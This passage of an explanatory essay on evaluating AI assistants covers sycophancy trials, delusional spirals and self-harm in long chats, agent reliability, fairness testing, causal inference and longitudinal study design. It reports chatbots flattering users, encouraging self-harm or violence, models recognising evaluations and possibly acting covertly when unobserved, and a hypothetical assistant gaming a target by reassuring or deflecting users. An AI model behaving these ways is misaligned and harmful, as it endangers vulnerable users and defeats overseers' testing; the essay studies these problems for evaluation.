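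Flattery might also turn users against the people they describe. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral chatbot did. Twelve conversations might have had a different effect. The main trial also relied entirely on participants' own reports, so it could not show whether their friends and partners noticed any change.

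Letting users pick a chatbot's style probably wouldn't protect them. When 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Mental-health risk that builds over time

For some users the consequences are far more serious than a slightly less satisfying social life. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), most of them psychiatrists or other clinicians, argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that the usual tests of chatbot safety are badly suited to mental illness.

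Morrin and colleagues point out that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes through hundreds of exchanges, while most tests score a reply after one or a few turns. They compare this to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice. A user may also stop sleeping, withdraw from friends or use the chatbot compulsively even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe.

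They also argue that similar words can come from very different states of mind. For example, two people might both write that they have discovered a hidden pattern in the news, but one is calm and would drop the idea if a friend objected, while the other is agitated and could not be persuaded to.

Even an accurate reading of someone's symptoms wouldn't be enough to predict harm. A psychiatrist's highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say the least, and a patient whose thoughts seem disorganised and detached from reality may pose no danger to anyone.

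Longer transcripts can address part of the problem with timing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) uses the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) then replayed excerpts from 18 users' conversations to newer models and scored their replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. A test that used only the excerpts would make the models look safer than they are in long conversations.

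Developers can test for this weakness and reduce it. Morrin and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which an August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable.

Morrin and colleagues want researchers to study the person as well as the text. Researchers would ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to keep talking, and then find out how they slept and behaved. Morrin and colleagues also propose linking donated transcripts to health records.

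Their article is an opinion piece that relies partly on press reports of individual tragedies. One report concerns a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly gave him instructions. Such reports are good reason to investigate, but they don't show how often similar conversations end in harm.

The 19 chat logs have the same limitation, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm. To learn what distinguishes dangerous conversations, they would also need similar ones that ended well. Moore, Anthis and colleagues therefore ask companies to share borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Even with those cases, researchers would need more evidence to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

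### Acting before anyone comes to harm

A safety team might object that this emphasis on later evidence is dangerous. If a user says they want to die and the assistant describes a method, the response is a failure whether or not the user acts on it. The team can see this within minutes, and it would be wrong to delay a fix until researchers have counted injuries.

The reply is right about such cases, and Morrin and colleagues agree that checks on individual chatbot responses remain essential for acute hazards. The 19 users' logs contained 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. In response to another 82 messages expressing violent thoughts about other people, it encouraged the violence in 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures). Anyone reading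 these exchanges at the time would have had reason to act.

Grading replies also lets developers fix faults before a model reaches users. In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of checks, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Part of that improvement arises because the researchers picked excerpts where the original chatbot had behaved badly. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, it showed such behaviour in only 50.3% of checks. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress, and it is still large.

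Even slow harms can have early signs. *EUDAIMONIA* checks single replies for flattery, claims of human experience and offers to replace human company. Within 19 months, the violation rate of xAI's Grok models fell from 67.3% to 13.8%. Models that did well on opening replies also tended to do well in conversations of up to five turns, so testing one reply is a reasonable guide to behaviour in a short conversation.

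It is harder to say whether fewer violations mean less harm. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some evidence on flattery, because it varied how the chatbot responded to people's views and then measured the effect on their lives. A rubric item that penalises flattery therefore has better support than most, although the effect was small and came from one model.

A reply that looks safe can also cause harm. Many assistants stop abruptly when a user mentions suicide, and they may score well on a rubric for doing so. Morrin and colleagues point out that patients whose psychotherapy ends prematurely tend to do worse, and that callers to crisis lines often improve while someone stays with them. This is a reason to find out what happens to people after a chatbot refuses before treating refusal as safe, though it doesn't prove that refusal harms anyone.

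| Harm | What a grader can catch early | What the transcript may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A reply that encourages it or supplies a method | A crisis that the user never mentions |
| Violence against someone | A threat, and a reply that encourages it | Whether the user means it |
| A false accusation | Insults, or certainty about someone the assistant has never heard from | Whether the accusation is true, and what it costs the other person |
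| A growing delusion | Replies that confirm it, and their increase over a long log | Lost sleep, isolation and how firmly the user believes it |
| Less satisfying friendships | Flattery | The loss of satisfaction |
| An unsafe product | A label that omits an allergen the user listed | An ingredient the user forgot, and who ate it |

Graders can also reward an assistant that takes into account what it doesn't know. The tenant's letter could set out his account and ask the landlord to explain the deduction, without calling her dishonest. He loses little by asking first if he is telling the truth, and if he has left out the burned carpet, the landlord can reply with a photograph, which may end the dispute.

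## Consistency, equal treatment and other patterns across many conversations

Suppose the tenant had admitted burning the carpet, and his landlord then asked the same assistant about the dispute, giving the same facts. If the assistant told each of them they were right, either reply might look reasonable on its own. Only someone who read both could see that the assistant sides with whoever is asking.

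That habit appears only across a set of conversations, so a single transcript can't show it. The same is true of reliability, the rarity of serious failures, equal treatment of different users, and consistent behaviour whether or not the model recognises a test. Evaluators can assess these qualities without following users over time, as they would have to for outcomes, but they need more transcripts, chosen to show the pattern in question.

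### Succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A shop that uses it to process eight refunds a day should expect at least one mistake on more than half of days.

The average also hides how an agent fails. Both agents in this invented example succeed 90% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
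|---|---|---|
| Pattern of failure | Always fails on the same 10% of tasks | Fails one time in ten on every task |
| Chance of completing a random task eight times out of eight | 90% | 43% |

Agent A always fails at the same tasks, so its owner can learn to do those by hand, but agent B can fail at any task, so its owner has to check everything. A transcript of one successful run could come from either agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference with a consistency score, which averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.64.

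The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy improved much more over that period than overall reliability, which improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on general research tasks. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, but most coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out.

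Real agents fall between A and B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked the resulting database.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

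Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks on all 20 attempts because its successes cluster on certain tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have done so on only about 3 tasks in 10,000. It leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on single attempts but by 30 points on completing a task every time, so an evaluator who ran each task once would miss most of the difference. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of tasks at least once, so a demonstration that used only its best attempts would make it look excellent.

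Recorded scores depend partly on luck too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran recorded tasks five times each. Only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time. For Anthropic's Sonnet, it attributes nearly a quarter of the variation in recorded scores to which run the benchmark had saved.

### Ruling out rare failures

Let p be the rate at which an assistant fails seriously. The chance that n independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate so high that this chance would be under 5%. The upper bound on p therefore solves

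(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 1 the bound is 95%, so one clean conversation rules out only an assistant that fails almost every time. For larger samples, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. With one failure among the 3,000, the sample would rule out only rates above about one in 630.

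Medical researchers call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out only complication rates above 3%.

Small samples of conversations can also easily miss rare failures. At the 0.076% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential to distort beliefs, a random sample of 300 conversations would contain no such case about 80% of the time. Even 3,000 conversations without a failure may not rule out a rate just under one in 1,000, which could mean thousands of failures a day for a popular product.

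The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none. If a judge model catches only 60% of failures, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 3 / (0.6 × 0.001) = 5,000 conversations without a flag.

Conversations are often not independent, either. Suppose the 3,000 come from 300 users, and each user's ten conversations always turn out alike. The sample is then only as informative as 300 independent conversations, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. A real user's conversations vary more, so the true bound would lie between the two. Test cases written from a few templates cause the same problem.

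Small groups of users are harder to cover. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 1% of an assistant's users are recovering from an eating disorder, 3,000 random conversations will include about 30 of theirs. If all 30 are clean, the upper bound for that group is still about 10%. Lowering it to one in 1,000 would take about 300,000 random conversations. The alternative is to search for these users deliberately, but their transcripts may not mention their illness.

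### Changing one fact at a time

An evaluator can't establish equal treatment just by comparing men's transcripts with women's, because men and women may ask for different things. Paired testing removes that difference in case mix. The evaluator sends the same request twice and changes one fact, such as the user's name, stated opinion or apparent expertise. If f(x, a) is the score of the reply to request x from a user with characteristic a, the effect of changing a to b is the average of

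f(x, b) − f(x, a)

over many requests. One pair is not enough, because two replies can differ by chance.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* with a request to ChatGPT for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the user's name makes no difference and each meaning comes up half the time, John will get engineering and Mary will get education in 25% of pairs by chance. The reverse will happen equally often. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

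Researchers replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations under different names. They didn't replay whole conversations because a different first reply could have led the user to write something else. A judge model found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies, and replies to men's and women's names didn't differ significantly in quality. Despite the low average, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story. All the models tested are now old, and the judge model's assessments matched people's less closely for race than for gender. The researchers also couldn't determine how the differences affected users, which would require evidence about outcomes.

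Explicit descriptions of a person can have much larger effects than names. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social details. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences, but a doctor reading only one recommendation might have found nothing odd about it.

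Detecting sycophancy also requires a comparison. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, treats it as causal, meaning that the model would have answered differently if the user had expressed a different view.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a version of the tenant and landlord test. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum, described each one to the models from both sides, and counted how often a model told both people that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of pairs through its programming interface and in 43.0% through its consumer app. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app than through the programming interface. Clearing both people can be consistent when nobody is at fault, but Reddit users had blamed one side in each of these conflicts.

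A low sycophancy score can also mean that a model resists correction. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a claim to factual questions and counted how often models adopted it. In half the cases, the model had initially been wrong and the claim was correct.

| Who makes the claim | Claude Opus 5 adopts it | Claude Sonnet 5 adopts it |
|---|---|---|
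| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as trustworthy | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also resisted good evidence far more often. An evaluator who tested only the user's claims would have missed this fault.

### The same task with different users

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) varies the whole user instead of a single fact. It tested 20 models on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. A language model plays the user, following a private description of someone who, for example, doubts themselves or always wants reasons. The facts of the task stay the same, and in every domain except mathematics, so do the opening question and the assistant's first reply. Those conversations therefore diverge only from the user's second message.

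On the same 132 customer service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.70% of conversations with self-doubting users but 71.97% with users who asked for reasons. Requests for reasons sometimes led assistants to escalate a case unnecessarily, and some other users left before the assistant had finished. The researchers chose this example because the gap was large. Averaged over all 20 models, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring kinds of user ranged from 1.57 points in mathematics to 8.98 in customer service.

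Which users the assistants serve best depends on the measure. In customer service, self-doubting users had the highest average task score (78.71) but the lowest score for having their expressed needs met (37.13). They wanted the assistant to check a fact they were unsure about, but it could complete the task without checking it.

In health, all 20 assistants covered more of the recommended questions and topics with an informed, forthcoming patient than with a reserved novice in a hurry, by an average of 7.08 points. The informed patients volunteered more of their medical history, so the assistants may not have treated the novices any worse. But treating everyone identically isn't good enough, because patients who volunteer little need to be asked more.

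Unlike a name swap, the benchmark can't show which trait caused a gap, because each simulated user combines several traits. The simulated users mostly matched their descriptions. In the five domains where each conversation received an overall verdict, a model checking for this passed an average of 95.70% of conversations. That doesn't establish that real people would behave the same way, and the benchmark doesn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

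### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

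This measures what models can recognise when asked, not what they notice unprompted or how they act on it. The transcripts may also have contained clues unrelated to testing. In a separate check on real-use transcripts, which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed.

If a model never mentions being tested in a transcript, that is weak evidence that it didn't recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. *Evaluation Awareness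 in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of six models and found that all of them represented test prompts differently from real ones.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism* cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Both results could be right, since the effect may depend on the model and the task. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

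One well-behaved test transcript could come from a model that always behaves well or from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Suppose the second kind of model detects 90% of tests and misbehaves in the rest. It would behave well in all of 30 independent tests only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so 30 clean transcripts would be good evidence against it. But if all 30 tests contain the same clue, the model detects either all of them or none, and it still has a 90% chance of behaving well in every one. Transcripts from real use are a better check because they show how the model behaves outside tests.

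### New versions and changing products

All these measurements apply to a particular product at a particular time. Klem and Peters describe their results as snapshots. DeepSeek's app and programming interface differed by 39 points, so a model's name may be a poor guide to what users encounter. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests over time because databases and tools change even when the model doesn't.

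The rule of three has the same restriction. If a developer collects 3,000 clean conversations and then updates the model, the bound of one in 1,000 applies only to the old version. The developer can quickly replay saved opening messages to the new version. But users wrote their later messages in response to the old one, so the developer needs new conversations, with real or simulated users, to find faults that emerge later.

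## Telling the assistant's effect from other causes

Suppose a developer phones 1,000 people two weeks after they asked its assistant about a lingering cough, and 600 say they have seen a doctor. The developer has outcomes, but it doesn't know how many of the 600 would have gone anyway.

The assistant's effect on a person is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with something else in its place. If Y(a) is the person's outcome with assistant a, and Y(b) is the outcome the same person would have had with alternative b, the effect is

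Y(a) − Y(b).

Nobody can observe both terms for the same person. Researchers instead estimate an average effect by finding other people who had b and who resemble the first group in everything else that affects the outcome. Most of the errors described in this section arise because the two groups differ in a way the researchers missed.

### Compared with what?

The size of the effect, and even its direction, depends on the choice of b. With invented figures for the cough:

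| What people would have had instead | Share who would have seen a doctor | Effect of the assistant (60% went) |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version of the assistant | 55% | 5 points more |
| A nurse on a phone line | 70% | 10 points fewer |
| No help | 40% | 20 points more |

A developer deciding whether to release an update needs the first figure, and a health service considering replacing its nurses needs the second. The third applies to people who have nobody else to ask. If a company quotes the third figure for users who would otherwise have phoned a nurse, it makes its assistant look useful even though the assistant has left those users worse off.

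METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is the gain from changing models, and it doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with no AI.

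Sometimes the only available comparison is with the past. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

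### Case mix

Hofer, Hayward and colleagues (1999), in *The Unreliability of Individual Physician "Report Cards"*, studied scores that rank doctors by their patients' results. They collected data on 3,642 people with type 2 diabetes and their 232 doctors at three sites, including a city teaching clinic and a large health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that employs its own doctors.

At the teaching clinic, 94% of patients had incomes under $15,000, compared with 18% at the HMO. The hospitalisation rate was 21% at the clinic and 11% at the HMO. Adjusting for age, income, education, other illnesses and general health brought the rates to 17% and 8%, so the clinic's was still about double. The clinic's care may have been worse, or its patients may have been sicker in ways the questionnaires missed.

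Case mix can also make the same model look safer in one product than in another. Suppose the rate of moderate or severe potential for disempowerment is 8% in conversations about relationships and 1% in those about software, roughly as Sharma and colleagues found. A product where 90% of conversations are about software and 10% are about relationships would have an overall rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. A product with an even split would have a rate of 4.5%, even though the model behaves identically in both.

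### Self-selection

People also choose whether to use an assistant. Those who ask one about a cough may be more worried than those who don't, and worried people see doctors more often. Medical studies have the same problem with volunteers. Of the patients Hofer and colleagues phoned, 18% declined to take part, and the doctors had already excluded some who were too ill for follow-up. The results therefore describe the patients who were willing and well enough to answer.

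Random assignment normally separates the assistant's effect from other causes, but only if people accept whatever they are assigned. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a trial in which 57 experienced open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. By then, many developers didn't want to work without it. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

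A trial can understate the benefit of AI if developers withhold tasks where it would help. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save half an hour on each of five and nothing on the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of those five tasks, the trial covers six hours of work and shows a saving of half an hour, or about 8%.

### Chance in small samples

Even two identical groups will have different results by luck. Hofer and colleagues found that, after full adjustment, differences between doctors accounted for 4% or less of the variation in patients' clinic visits, hospital stays, laboratory use and blood sugar control. The rest was due to chance and to unmeasured facts about the patients. Averaging over more patients reduces the noise. If c is the doctor's share of the variation, the reliability of a score based on n patients is

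n × c / (1 + (n − 1) × c).

Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum for judging an individual, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in practice. With c at 0.04, the average sample of 16 patients per doctor gives a reliability of only 0.40, and reaching 0.80 takes about 100 patients. The typical HMO doctor had 29 patients with diabetes, and no doctor had more than 85. For hospital stays, c was about 0.01, so reaching 0.80 would take about 400 patients.

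Researchers usually follow up only a small fraction of a popular assistant's millions of users. In METR's second trial, the ten developers who had also been in an earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance, even setting aside the missing tasks.

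Chance also makes extreme results drift back towards the average. When Hofer and colleagues picked out the tenth of HMO doctors whose patients had the worst blood sugar control in 1991, those doctors' scores tended to improve in 1992 even with the same patients, because some had just had a bad year. People often turn to an assistant on a bad day, so a developer who measured their mood then and again a week later would probably see an improvement even if the assistant had no effect.

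### Dropout: a year with Character.AI

Studies that follow people over time lose some of them. In Hofer and colleagues' study, another 15% of patients agreed to join but never returned the first questionnaire. The losses were much larger in a study of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters such as friends, partners or mentors.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users and invited them to answer again about a year later. Only 439 did. Nearly 60% of the original group had stopped using Prolific, the website that had recruited and paid them, so the researchers could no longer reach them. Almost all of the roughly 480 people they could still reach answered.

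Other things being equal, people were more likely to return for the second survey if they were single, had lower well-being at the start, and used chatbots less intensively. This makes a simple comparison of the two surveys' averages misleading. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 in the second. Some of that fall may be real, but some probably reflects who came back.

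Zhang and colleagues used a method called Heckman correction to allow for this. They first used the answers from the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return. This gives each person a score z, where a higher z means a higher chance. They then calculated

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z),

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to its left, which is the estimated probability of returning. λ is largest for people who returned against the odds. Such people probably had some unrecorded reason for returning, and if that reason is also related to their well-being, including λ in the equation for well-being allows for it.

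The correction depends on assumptions that researchers can't fully test with the data. It assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a bell curve, and it works best when some factor affects whether people return but is unrelated to their well-being. The strongest candidate is the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific, which predicted returning better than anything else. But someone who spends many hours on paid surveys may also be short of money or company. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

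The researchers found a chain of weak associations. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Those who used them intensively a year later spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The same pattern held for companionship use and for how freely users disclosed personal matters.

The abstract attributes the lower well-being mainly to less time with other people, which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. All the figures are in standard deviations. One extra unit of chatbot intensity at follow-up was associated with 0.02 lower well-being through less time in person and 0.06 lower through other routes. The larger figure wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show it is zero. If both estimates are taken at face value, less time in person accounts for about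 a quarter of the total decrease of 0.08, and that total would move an average person only to about the 47th percentile of well-being.

The study also cannot show by itself that chatbots caused any of this. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start but did not assign people to use chatbots more or less. They measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and well-being, so the order of events is unknown. A woman who lost her job in the year between the surveys might have become unhappy, stopped seeing colleagues and begun talking to a chatbot in the evenings. Her answers would fit the chain even if the chatbot had comforted her.

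One of the researchers' checks leaves this possibility open. They replaced chatbot use at follow-up with simulated values for use earlier in the year. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the simulated values moved closer to use at the start. Recent use may matter most, or people may use chatbots more while they are unhappy. Guingrich and Graziano avoided this problem by assigning people at random, but their Replika trial lasted only three weeks.

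### Mistaken self-report

The patients in Hofer and colleagues' study reported their own clinic visits and hospital stays, which they had experienced but could forget. When an evaluator asks users how much an assistant helped, the users have to imagine what they would have done without it, which they can't remember because it never happened.

METR's first trial showed how wrong the answers can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The results below are scaled to a task that would take an hour without AI.

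| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| What the developers forecast | 46 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 48 minutes |
| What the trial found | 71 minutes |

The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40%. The trial's figure also came from the developers, who reported the time they had spent on each task. Their reports were evidently accurate enough to compare work done with and without AI, even though they couldn't judge its effect themselves.

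METR measured the slowdown with AI tools from early 2025. By February 2026, it believed that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, although its second trial couldn't measure by how much. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

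The choice of comparison also explains why a gain in speed can differ from a gain in value. If a researcher uses AI to build in one hour a chart that would have taken ten, she has worked ten times as fast. But without AI she might never have made the chart, and its value to her project may be small.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried to estimate the missing comparison from transcripts. A judge model read summaries of 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The judge usually gave longer times than people did, and because it read each transcript separately, it missed work undone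 in a later session. The transcripts also left out everything the staff did without AI. In one check of eight completed changes, a staff member would not have made the equivalent of 3.5 of them without AI.

### Graders who know how it ended

Knowing the outcome can also distort a judgement of the help itself. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases of patient injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw only one version. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points.

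The reviewers may have been reasonable to suspect that a permanent injury resulted from a mistake the summary left out. Participants in Baron and Hershey's (1988) experiments had no such reason for suspicion, because they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, even though those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

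This matters when a transcript includes the outcome. If the woman with the cough returns to report that she has pneumonia, a grader may decide that "within a week or so" was careless advice. If she reports that the cough has gone, the same words may seem sensible. Graders of agent runs often see whether the final tests passed before they assess the steps. AHRQ hosts advice to hide the patient's outcome from anyone classifying a diagnostic mistake. An evaluator of assistants can do the same by cutting the transcript just before the outcome appears and revealing the rest only after collecting the grade.

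Cutting the transcript short won't help when a conversation reaches reviewers through a lawsuit or news report, because they already know how it ended. Mixing it with similar conversations that ended well, with names and endings removed, would at least give them something to compare it with. Evaluators can also test a judge model for outcome bias, following Caplan and colleagues' method, by giving it the same conversation with two different endings and checking whether its grade for the advice changes.

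### When an outcome becomes a target

People whose pay or reputation depends on an outcome measure have a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest. Hofer and colleagues calculated what would happen if the HMO doctors with the worst scores for blood sugar control dropped the one to three patients with the highest levels and replaced them with average ones. Most of these doctors would score substantially better the next year. About half of the improvement would have happened anyway, because extreme results tend to move back toward the average, but the other half would come from dropping the patients. Even detailed adjustment for case mix didn't remove the advantage. No doctor in the study is known to have done this, but any who did would be dropping the patients who most needed care.

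The US Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program led to a dispute over whether a target had caused deaths. Since October 2012, Medicare, the public insurer that mainly covers older Americans, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. The programme began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and readmissions for these conditions fell. Supporters credit better discharge planning and follow-up. Critics worry that hospitals also turned away people who needed a bed, or kept them under observation. Observation stays and deaths at home don't count as readmissions.

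In 2018, two teams examined deaths among Medicare patients. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues found that after the programme began, deaths within 30 days of discharge increased among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. Rohan Khera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge had already been rising among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, and that the rise didn't speed up when the government announced the programme or when the penalties started.

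The disagreement is largely about Y(b), the number of patients who would have died without the programme. Most hospitals came under the rules at the same time, so researchers had to estimate this number by projecting earlier trends forward, and the result depends on how they do it. Hospitals may also have stopped admitting milder cases, which would leave them with sicker patients and a higher death rate even if care had not got worse. The evidence doesn't establish that the programme caused deaths, but the fall in readmissions doesn't show that patients were better off.

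A developer could set a similar target by rewarding an assistant when few users return with the same problem. The assistant could meet it by solving more problems, by reassuring people who ought to ask again, or by sending difficult cases elsewhere, as the doctors could with their patients. To find out which had happened, the developer would have to contact the people who never came back.

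## How to design a longitudinal evaluation

A longitudinal evaluation measures the same people at several times. To learn what happens to people who stop writing to an assistant, a developer has to arrange to follow them before they leave. The example study below is invented, but it borrows from two recent experiments. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to randomly selected outpatients at a hospital in Sichuan, China, before their appointments. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks.

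### The question and the episode

The study question should name the people, the alternative, the outcome and the time period. "Is the assistant good for people's health?" is too vague to test. Researchers could instead test whether talking to the assistant, compared with reading a page of standard health advice, reduces harmful delay over the next eight weeks among adults who bring it a cough that has lasted at least three weeks. Harmful delay here means that someone has a serious chest illness and treatment doesn't start within two weeks. The researchers should register the question and their planned analysis before they collect data, so that they can't later choose whichever result looks best.

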